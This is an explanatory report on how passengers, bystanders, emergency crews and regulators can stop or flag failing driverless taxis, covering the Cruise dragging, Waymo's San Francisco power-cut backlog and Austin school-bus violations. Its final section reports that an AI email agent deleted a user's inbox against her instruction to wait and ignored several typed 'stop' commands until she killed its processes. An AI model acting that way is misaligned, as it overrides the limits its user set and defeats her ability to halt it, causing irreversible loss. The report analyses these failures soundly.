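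So many calls probably failed for two reasons. The first is an alert flood. A support center with few staff can handle cars that break down one at a time, but not more than 100 that stop on the same evening. The second is that the cars and the SOS calls may have relied on the same connection. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that experts suspected disrupted communication links had caused the stall, and the same fault may have cut off some of the calls. The agency also reported that the app kept showing trips as running normally, so passengers could not rely on it to detect a problem.

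The cars in Wuhan had already stopped, so a better stop button would not have helped. Stopping had not made them safe, because passengers were sitting in live traffic. The door seems to have been the most reliable control, and it did not depend on Baidu's staff. But anyone who used it on the expressway had to step out among moving vehicles.

An operator can prepare for many cars failing at once by making sure that the cars can pull over without contacting its servers and that emergency calls have a backup connection. It also needs extra staff it can call on. Overloaded staff can cause problems for people outside the cars too, including emergency crews.

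### What the rules require

Regulators have begun to require controls for passengers, but mostly ones that request a stop. The EU's 2022 regulation requires a way for passengers to request a "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which the car slows to a standstill in the safest possible place. They must also be able to get out once it has stopped. If the manufacturer's safety plan relies on remote staff, passengers must be able to call them from inside the car.

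After such a stop, the regulation lets the car move again only once the cause is confirmed to be gone, and the car's own self-checks can confirm this. The rule for emergency stops on factory machines is stricter, because a person must deliberately reset them. If a passenger stopped the car because of a fault that its self-checks had missed, those same checks could let it move again with the fault still present.

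In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Passengers in vehicles without a driver's seat must at least be able to request a stop (All About Industries, *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*). The regulation for approving vehicles is not yet in force. Countries have six months from July 30, 2026 to object, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do (United Nations notice, 2026).

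China is preparing its own regulation. Its representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the regulation was based on the UN's draft global rules, with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reported that China also stopped issuing new licenses for autonomous vehicles after the stall in Wuhan. Stopping new licenses limits how many cars could fail together but gives passengers no more control over them.

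California's 2018 rules for testing cars without a driver required a communication link that let passengers talk to a remote operator if the car failed. Passengers can use this link to flag a problem, but only if the connection is working. US federal regulators are meanwhile removing requirements for manual controls. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026) reported that regulators cleared Zoox in July 2026 to charge for rides in cars without steering wheels, and that a proposal to allow robotaxis without brake pedals was pending. A brake pedal is of little use to someone in the back seat, but removing it leaves passengers with no manual brake at all, which strengthens the case for requiring a dedicated emergency stop in its place.

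### How often passengers use the controls

The rider guides from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla include no figures for how often passengers press these controls, or how often they have a good reason. Such figures would help settle the argument between operators and passengers. If most emergency stops were pranks that left cars in traffic, operators would have good grounds for restricting them, but if many came from passengers like Johns, whose cars were malfunctioning, the case for a hard stop would be much stronger.

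Operators probably already have much of the evidence they need to judge whether a passenger's emergency stop was justified. When a passenger uses the emergency stop in a Tesla robotaxi, the car can save a recording of up to 30 seconds, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*. Staff could compare the recording with the car's logs and the passenger's explanation.

The EU's regulation would make this harder for an outside investigator. It requires the car to log events such as collisions, failures and the start of a minimal risk maneuver, but the list has no separate entry for a passenger's request. The log must also give the reason for an event "as appropriate", so a manufacturer could record there that a passenger asked for the stop. But if the car ignored the request, there might be no maneuver to log, and the log would then miss the most important cases.

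Interpreting a count of button presses would also require a count of rides or miles. According to Funk and O'Neil, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, has found that most companies do not report how many miles their autonomous vehicles drive. Operators would also have to publish how many additional problems the presses helped detect.

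## Bystanders and emergency crews facing a driverless taxi

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove off with her trapped underneath. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. It had no passengers, so only passers-by and Cruise's remote staff in Arizona could notice the mistake.

The driver of a Nissan had hit the woman first, as she crossed against the signal, and the impact threw her into the taxi's lane. Cruise (2024) later released an investigation that included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent reconstructed the next nine seconds:

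1. The taxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.
2. The software tried to work out which part of the car had hit something. The car's lidar, which senses objects with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, so the software wrongly concluded that the impact was on the side.
3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software was designed to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.
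4. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the car moved off. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.
5. One wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated this as a fault and stopped the car.

The software never determined that a person was under the car. A check for mechanical faults stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued dragging the person for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

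Pulling over was meant to be a safety feature, and the EU requires a similar maneuver when a passenger asks a driverless car to stop. In this case, the safe choice was to stay where the car had already stopped. Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. He suspects that Cruise's engineers were under pressure to keep cars moving because the public had criticized the company for stalled cars that blocked traffic.

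### What people on the street could do

An external stop button would not have prevented the dragging, because nobody could have pressed it in the instant before the car moved off. Cruise's remote assistance staff, who respond to queries from a driverless car or guide it from a distance, connected within about five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

Parker and Behle's *Witness describes saving woman trapped under Cruise car* (2023) reported that Lee Goins, a paratransit driver, was passing when he noticed tennis shoes in the street and then a body under the car. He asked bystanders whether anyone had called the police. Nobody had, so he dialed 911, then stayed with the woman and tried to keep her calm. A delivery cyclist, Austin Tutone, also comforted her, according to SFist's *Driver Strikes Pedestrian Near Fifth and Market* (2023). CarAdvice's *‘Robo-taxi’ traps hit-and-run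 victim in San Francisco* reported that bystanders could not move the car, whose rear wheel was on her leg. They also could not make sure it would stay where it was.

One of the car's cameras had a view of the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify them as part of a person. Goins saw much the same thing and realized almost at once that it was a person.

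Cruise's remote staff seem to have understood it too. One of them later recalled seeing the woman land on the hood and hearing the bumps. But Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever contacted the city's emergency dispatchers. A bystander's call reached the dispatchers about two minutes after the crash and brought help, though Cruise's staff may not have learned anything new from it.

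Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash. They used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep it still. Cruise then disabled the car, and firefighters lifted it off the woman with rescue tools. Until Cruise disabled the car, the people beside her had no assurance that it wouldn't move by itself again, as it had once already.

### How Cruise lost its permit

The next day, Cruise briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed the department ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The department learned of the later movement from another government agency. Investigators hired by Cruise concluded that its staff had played the full video, or tried to, over a poor internet connection. But nobody had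 pointed out that the car had dragged someone, even though more than 100 employees already knew.

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the company.

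It took 22 days to halt Cruise's driverless cars in California, partly because the regulator, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), depended on the operator for information. Driverless cars also often got stuck in traffic, and the DMV knew of these incidents only from social media and news reports, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The companies presumably knew when their own cars were stuck but had not told the DMV, which learned of it partly from videos posted by bystanders.

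### The controls California now requires

In 2024, California passed AB 1777 to give emergency crews more power over driverless cars. Its main requirements took effect on July 1, 2026. The law's text, available on FindLaw, covers the first four controls in this table, and the last two are the ones everyone else has.

| Control | Who can use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | Dispatchers, police, firefighters and other emergency officials | Reaches a remote operator within 30 seconds |
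| Voice link on the car | Emergency officials near the car | Reaches a remote operator within 30 seconds |
| Manual override, on cars that have one | Police and firefighters | Lets them immobilize the car or move it themselves |
| Area order | Emergency officials | Requires the company to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area |
| 911 call | Anyone | Reaches a dispatcher, who can use the emergency phone line |
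| Standing in front of the car, or putting a cone on its hood | Anyone | Keeps the car still while its software detects an obstacle |

The manual override is the closest of these to a hard stop. The phone line and voice link are ways to flag a problem, but the law requires the remote operator who answers to be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

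An area order helps at a fire or a shooting, where the crew wants every driverless car to stay away and has no time to deal with each one. The company has two minutes to send the order to its cars, but the law sets no deadline for the cars to leave, and a car in heavy traffic may take much longer than two minutes.

The override is also less useful in practice because companies' cars work differently, and crews may not know which kind they are facing. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, wants a single standard for immobilizing the cars, opening their doors and contacting staff. He said that firefighters on a four-minute response would not look up the model and the company, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. California requires companies to train crews and give them instructions, but this is a weaker solution than a standard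 control because firefighters have to remember the right instructions for each company's cars.

In April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that let it limit a company's fleet size or where its cars may drive, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. A company whose cars enter an area after an order to stay out may face these limits or lose its permit.

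Since July 1, police have also been able to flag bad driving by issuing a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). An officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers, and the company then has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and the rules set no penalty. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation noted that it was unclear how the police could check that a notice had arrived. Notices are easy to lose when they go through the company they concern, and having police send a copy directly to the DMV would fix that with little extra work.

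### Texas and the first months of the new rules

Texas also tightened its rules in 2026 after driverless taxis blocked emergency crews. Companies will need a license and an emergency response plan, and the state will oversee their fleets more closely, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In one Texas incident, a civilian filmed a Waymo blocking emergency vehicles during a deadly shooting at a bar, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. Crews can use a response plan to find out how to stop a car or whom to call, though calling helps only if someone answers.

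California's rules are too new to judge by their results. In July 2026, the month they took effect, the federal road safety regulator told self-driving car developers in a letter that some cars were driving through emergency scenes, ignoring flares and traffic cones, and obstructing ambulances. The letter covered the whole country, so it cannot show whether California's approach is working, but it does show that crews still needed better controls.

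Companies in California must now report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. They must include how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. If area orders and faster phone lines work, these stops should become shorter and rarer.

### Why passers-by do not get the same controls

AB 1777 gives none of its new controls to passers-by, and there are good reasons for caution. A stop button on the outside of a car would let a stranger trap the people inside, and some Waymo passengers have already faced threats from people on the street. A passer-by might also stop a car where other traffic could hit it, whereas police can close the lane. Emergency crews have training, and their employers can discipline them if they abuse an override. The override can also let someone drive the car away, so giving everyone access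 would make theft easier.

But crews have to get there first, and in the Cruise crash about six minutes passed between the bystander's 911 call and the crew's request to keep the car still. Under the new law, the dispatcher who takes such a call can phone the company immediately. This should eliminate most of the delay, as long as the dispatcher thinks to call and the company answers.

Some emergencies leave even less time. Meg Brigman tried to save Kit Kat, a cat that was under a Waymo for only about 25 seconds. Even if she had been able to use a voice link that met California's standard, the company would have had 30 seconds to answer.

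A bystander's control could be weaker than a firefighter's and still have saved the cat. For example, a call button could keep a stationary car still until a member of staff answered and looked through the cameras. Holding a stationary car is generally less dangerous than stopping a moving one. If staff answered within 30 seconds, a prank would delay the passengers by perhaps a minute. If someone used the button to trap a passenger, staff could release the car.

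The main weakness of such a button is that it depends on staff being available. If staff were overloaded, cars could stand in the road for a long time, so the hold would need a time limit. A short hold would still give someone time to lure out a cat or pull a child away from a wheel.

### Stopping a car with a cone or a body

Strangers can halt these cars even without access to a stop button. In 2023, activists immobilized driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation. This presumably works because the software will not drive into anything it classifies as an obstacle. Standing in front of the car has a similar effect, and people who want to harass a passenger can also stop the car this way.

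A cone or a person's body is in effect a wordless stop request, which works only if the car's software detects it and yields. This makes it better suited to misuse than to emergencies, because a harasser can stand in full view of the sensors, while a bystander may be trying to warn about something the sensors have missed. Brigman kept the Waymo in place only until she moved aside, and the Cruise car drove off with a woman under its wheels.

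Operators could protect passengers from harassers by making cars quicker to drive around people who block them, but this would weaken bystanders' only direct way to stop a car. Alerting staff whenever someone blocks a car for more than a few seconds would be safer, because a person looking through the car's cameras is more likely than the software to tell a harasser from someone pointing at a trapped child.

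California's new reports may reveal little about how often this happens. They cover only cars that a person had to drive or retrieve. The company does not have to report a stop if the harasser walks away or someone lifts off the cone, and the car then continues by itself. The details the committee lists also omit the cause of the stop, so a protest could look the same as a software fault.

### The San Francisco power cut

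On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote assistance to confirm the safest choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and there was a "concentrated spike" in requests. The requests backed up, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

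This flood of alerts came from the AI system, not from people pressing buttons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 staff can each answer one question a minute and the cars usually send 10 a minute, so every car gets a prompt answer. If a power cut raises the number to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car in line will wait half an hour. Even if the questions then fall back to 10 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another hour.

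Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times that day. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported after a city hearing in March 2026 that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

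Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one of those calls. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency crews. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally and demanded that the company take its cars off the streets.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure". It was sensible for each car to request help when its software was uncertain, but the plan failed because so many cars did this at the same time. Some cars were also blocking one another, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order, as Stanford CIS pointed out. That is hard to do if staff deal with each car separately.

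Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. A phone line and a voice link are of little use without a connection, so crews need the manual override most in a disaster. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the incident showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

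During the power cut, Waymo paused its service and sent its cars a command to pull over. Afterwards, it began giving them more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation. It also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

Fewer questions should mean a smaller backlog, but Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution, and reducing them leaves more decisions to the software. That is reasonable if staff nearly always confirmed what the car was already going to do, which Waymo presumably has the records to check. At the hearing, its representatives would not say how many remote operators it has for each car, or when it would have more capacity. Without this information, the city cannot tell how large a surge the company could handle next time.

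California's 30-second rule now applies to the hotline and should push companies to keep enough staff for emergency calls. It would be safest to give the hotline its own staff who don't handle the cars' requests for help, so that they remain available when the cars have problems.

### Sleeping passengers and 911

Remote staff can also overload emergency crews. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo during a six-minute ride home from a birthday party in Los Angeles. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Nearly an hour after the ride had ended, firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right.

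A taxi driver would shake a sleeping passenger awake, but a driverless taxi can't. Transport Topics reported that Austin recorded 99 calls about unresponsive passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, and that only about 3% of them led to a trip to the hospital. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such calls in 2025.

Austin's total amounts to only about one call every three days, but each call can take up a lot of resources. If the remote assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack. Roger Patterson, a commander with the local emergency medical service, told the city council that the calls tie up crews who may be needed elsewhere.

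The remote staff are right to call for help when they cannot rule out an emergency. About three of the 99 passengers did need to go to the hospital, and ignoring the calls could have killed someone. A better way to reduce false alarms would be to give staff more information before they call, such as readings from a breathing sensor. A louder cabin alarm might also wake many people who sleep through a voice.

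Companies may have little reason to pay for such improvements while the city sends a crew for free. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving in this way. Charging companies for false alarms would give them a reason to improve their checks, but it could make staff hesitate to call about a passenger who is dying. Basing the charge on a company's false alarms over a whole year would put less pressure on staff deciding whether to make a particular call.

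## School bus cameras that caught Waymo's failures in Austin

Bystanders are usually the ones who see a driverless car fail, but in Austin, Texas, school bus cameras recorded the failures. The city's school district, Austin ISD, has cameras on all 519 of its buses to record drivers who pass while children are getting on or off. During the 2025–26 school year, they repeatedly recorded Waymo's driverless taxis passing in this way, which makes Austin a good test of whether outsiders catch failures that an operator's self-monitoring misses.

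When an Austin school bus stops for children, its red lights flash and arms with stop signs swing out from its side. Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait until the bus moves again, as NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* explained. Cameras on the bus film vehicles that pass an extended arm, and the district mails tickets.

By October 2025, the cameras had recorded 12 violations by Waymo cars. Some cars drove past the first stop arm and stopped abruptly beside the bus. Others stopped for a few seconds and then drove around it. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

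On October 29, the district's lawyers asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem. They wrote again on November 20. That letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reported 19 violations, or about 1.5 a week. In one of the latest cases, a car stopped for a student and then drove on while the student was still in the road.

### Why the cars drove on

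Waymo explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In a software release dated August 20, 2025, Waymo changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September, and some encounters with school buses then went like this:

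1. The car stopped or slowed down for the bus.
2. Using the new predictions, the software concluded that the car might be in the bus's way.
3. The software moved the car forward to clear the way, while the stop arm was still out.

In the Cruise crash in San Francisco, as in Austin, the car had already stopped and should have stayed there, but a feature with a sensible purpose made it move.

Waymo changed the software so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying still for a school bus. It installed the update across the fleet between November 5 and November 17. On November 5, it told the district that it had made "certain software updates". The district later complained that five violations had followed. The last of these was on November 14, when some cars may still have had the old software, so the five violations do not show that the fix failed.

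A violation on December 1 was harder to excuse. A Waymo passed a school bus as students were boarding, after the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The next day, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the update, so the recall took no cars off the road. It mainly put the defect and the remedy on record with NHTSA, which could then check whether the remedy worked.

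The district also helped Waymo test its cars. In early December it provided seven buses and a parking lot, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026, the count had reached 24.

That makes five violations in roughly eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the update, or about 0.6 a week, down from 1.5. The update probably helped, although school holidays account for part of the drop.

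### A remote worker's wrong answer

One of the January violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, published its early findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, in clear daylight, an empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction:

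1. The Waymo stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus.
5. A remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

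The software had stopped correctly and asked for help when it was uncertain. The person who responded released the car, although a human check should have made it safer. Waymo's November update could not have prevented this, because that update dealt with cars that moved off to clear the way. Bus cameras record a violation whatever its cause, so they kept catching violations when the cause changed.

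School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the evidence in its headline, because the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the worker answered "No". The images may have been unclear, or the passing traffic may have suggested that the bus had finished loading. Waymo and the district later tested the lighting patterns on stop arms, so the signals may also have been hard to recognize. In its account, the NTSB does not mention a backlog like the one that had overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco three weeks earlier.

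One worker's "no" should not be enough to release the car, because a wrong "no" could have sent it toward a child, while a wrong "yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting a little longer. Waymo could require a second worker to agree, but two people looking at the same poor image may well make the same mistake. It would be safer to keep the car still until its own software also detected that the stop arms had folded away. The bus driver knew that children were boarding but had no way to tell the car or the worker in Michigan.

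NHTSA had already identified remote assistance as a possible weakness. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, asked Waymo to describe the role of remote staff around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. Waymo's reply was due on January 20, eight days after the remote staff's wrong answer.

### What Waymo already knew

The case for outside reporting is weaker if Waymo's own checks found each problem first. The table compares what the company knew with what outsiders had recorded, using Waymo's recall report, the district's records and the federal documents.

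| Date | Waymo's own checks | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | Field monitoring detected a car passing a school bus; no ticket followed | Someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo passing a school bus |
| October 2025 | Engineers studying a rise in such events found the fault and wrote a fix | Austin's cameras had recorded 12 violations |
| October 29–30, 2025 | A safety committee decided on October 30 to install the fix ahead of schedule | The district had demanded action the day before |
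| December 1, 2025 | Waymo had finished installing the fix two weeks earlier | An Austin camera recorded another violation |
| January 12, 2026 | A remote worker had told the car that the bus had no active signals | An Austin camera recorded the car passing the bus |

Waymo says that its own monitoring detected what it calls the first known event, and that its engineers had written a fix before the district's letter arrived. If so, the cameras did not discover the original fault and may have added little to detection at this stage.

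But Waymo recognized only later that the September event came from this fault. It linked only 12 tickets to the fault, all for violations between September 25 and November 14. The first of these violations came before the engineers' analysis in October, but the company did not explain whether such tickets had prompted that analysis. The district's count of 19 violations went back to the start of the school year, so at least seven were not among those 12. Some of these may have happened before most of the fleet received the faulty software in mid-September, and others may have had causes that the recall did not address.

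Outsiders contributed more after the update. Waymo was telling reporters that its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, while the district had video of the December 1 violation. In January, a Waymo worker wrongly confirmed that there was nothing to stop for. Waymo might have found that mistake by reviewing the car's footage, but the district had independent evidence of it.

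NHTSA asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident and, if Waymo had found it internally, by what process. The answers would directly measure how much the cameras added to Waymo's own detection. But in a November 2026 filing, NHTSA marked the total number of incidents and the number from Waymo as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

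### The request to stop at bus times

The district could flag violations, but it had no power to halt the cars. In its November 20 letter, it demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's school district also asked Waymo not to offer rides at pickup and drop-off times.

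Wayne Sneed, the school district's police chief, said Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and "respectfully declined to stop operating", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). On November 24, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, Tanya Topka, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to, in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). The email contained no order to stop, and the cars kept running.

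When Reuters asked Waymo why it would not halt its cars around Austin's schools, the company did not answer directly, as Carrier Management (2025) reported. Its other statements amount to a defense:

- The update had "meaningfully improved performance" to a level better than human drivers.
- In the incidents the district reported, the cars had moved cautiously and only when nobody was in their path.
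- The fault had caused no collisions, and the cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus.
- Waymo's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to its chief safety officer, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

Sneed replied that the December 1 violation showed the changes "did not resolve the issue or our concerns". The district's video of a student still in the road is also hard to reconcile with the claim about caution. Even a clear path offers limited reassurance, because a school bus can hide a child about to step out from behind it. The law requires drivers to wait whether or not they can see anyone.

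The district had the better argument in November. Waymo had admitted a fault and nobody outside the company had verified the fix, so the cautious course was to keep the cars away from loading buses until someone had. But the district's demand would have stopped the service for more than eight hours on a school day, including both rush hours. The district knows where and when its buses stop, so Waymo could have used the bus timetable to keep cars off those streets for a few minutes at a time. This would have protected most of the children with far fewer lost rides.

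### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's strongest point is that human drivers pass school buses too. If the taxis had stopped running, some of their passengers would have traveled in cars with human drivers, who might have posed a greater risk to children.

Human drivers committed most of the violations. The district mailed more than 6,700 tickets between August and late November 2025. Its cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo over roughly the same period, so Waymo's share was about 0.3%.

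That figure does not show whether Waymo's cars were safer, because it leaves out how often they encountered a stopped school bus. If they made up 1% of the vehicles that did, they broke the law less than a third as often as average, but if they made up 0.1%, they broke it nearly three times as often as average. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of these encounters for each of its cars, which is necessary for the comparison. Waymo's pedestrian injury figure cannot replace that number because it covers the company's driving in general.

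Amy Witherite, a lawyer critical of the industry, argued that a human who broke the law 20 times around school buses would lose their license immediately, according to School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026). The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because its cars were driving about two million miles a week across the country, and we should expect more violations over that distance than from any one person's driving.

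But the cars also share their software, so a fault can recur anywhere in the fleet until Waymo corrects it. Tickets seem to change human drivers' behavior one driver at a time, and Hafezizadeh said the district had fewer repeat offenders after it installed its current camera system in 2024. A ticket to Waymo doesn't affect how the cars drive until an engineer changes the software, though a good fix then improves every car.

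### The 2026–27 school year

Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on March 25, 2026, while children were boarding, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

On November 6, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the 2025 update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA could go on to demand another recall, though the inquiry itself is not a finding that the fix failed.

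Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, a claim St-Pierre (2026) also reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Austin's schools were about to reopen on August 17, when Aldis (2026) reported on the preparations in *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts*, so the claim covers roughly the first 11 or 12 weeks of the new school year. The cameras recorded about 19 violations in a similar period a year earlier. If Waymo is right, its cars have improved a great deal in Austin.

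However, the claim covers only citations, and a city without cameras on its buses may issue very few. NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the update was complete also suggests that Austin's figures are an incomplete guide to the whole fleet. The district recorded 19 violations before that point and only a handful afterwards. If NHTSA counted all of these, it must have learned of many later incidents from other cities or from Waymo. But it may have counted only some of the Austin cases, since its summary lists just eight citations from the district.

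### Why few bystanders have a channel like this

Austin's cameras filmed every bus route on every school day and produced evidence with a date and a place. No one had to notice a problem and decide to act, as someone did with the stop button at Davis station, where commuters walked past a trapped man. The district had installed the cameras to fine human drivers, so the system was already running when Waymo's software changed.

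The law also made the evidence easy to judge, because the district only had to prove that a car had passed a bus with its stop arm out, not that it had driven dangerously. A bystander's video can be easier to dispute. In the Atlanta incident, Waymo said that the bus had been blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign had not been visible.

Finally, the district was hard for Waymo to ignore. It has its own police force and lawyers, it could issue fines, and its police met with Waymo every month. Meg Brigman, who tried to save the cat under a Waymo in San Francisco, had none of these advantages.

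Even city police may lack this kind of evidence. At those monthly meetings, Austin's police department told Waymo that officers had seen its cars drive around them and ignore their directions when the traffic light was green. Waymo replied that it had made progress in understanding gestures. No automatic camera recorded these cases, so the police had nothing like the district's 19 videos.

In Atlanta, a lone bystander's phone video went viral and led NHTSA to open its first investigation on October 17, 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation, lists only that incident, although Austin's cameras had been recording similar ones for weeks. If the Austin district had also sent NHTSA the tickets it was sending Waymo, the regulator would have been alerted to a pattern without a viral video.

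## Why a user could not stop an agent from deleting email

Austin's school district could record Waymo's failures but had no power to stop its cars. Summer Yue had much more control over her AI agent, which ran on her own computer, yet she could not stop it from her phone.

Yue is a director of AI alignment at Meta, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she gave an AI agent access to her email inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own computers and instruct by chat message. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account, quoted on Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), the same approach had worked well on a small test inbox.

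The agent started deleting email in Yue's real inbox. Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. New commands from the agent kept appearing. A comment in one described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep.

Yue ran to the computer, a Mac mini, "like I was defusing a bomb". She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reported. This was a hard stop, since she made the operating system end the running programs.

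According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but Goldman (2026) wrote in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that it deleted the entire inbox. The commands apparently moved emails to the trash, so Yue may have been able to recover them.

### How an agent runs

An agent like Yue's works in a loop:

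1. The program sends the model the conversation so far, including the user's instructions and the results of earlier steps.
2. The model produces text that requests an action, such as a search of the inbox.
3. The program carries out the action, using its access to the email account.
4. The program adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model.

The loop usually ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another request. At each step, the model's only record of the task is the text that the program sends it. A typed "stop" must therefore be in that text before the model can respond to it, and this can go wrong in three ways.

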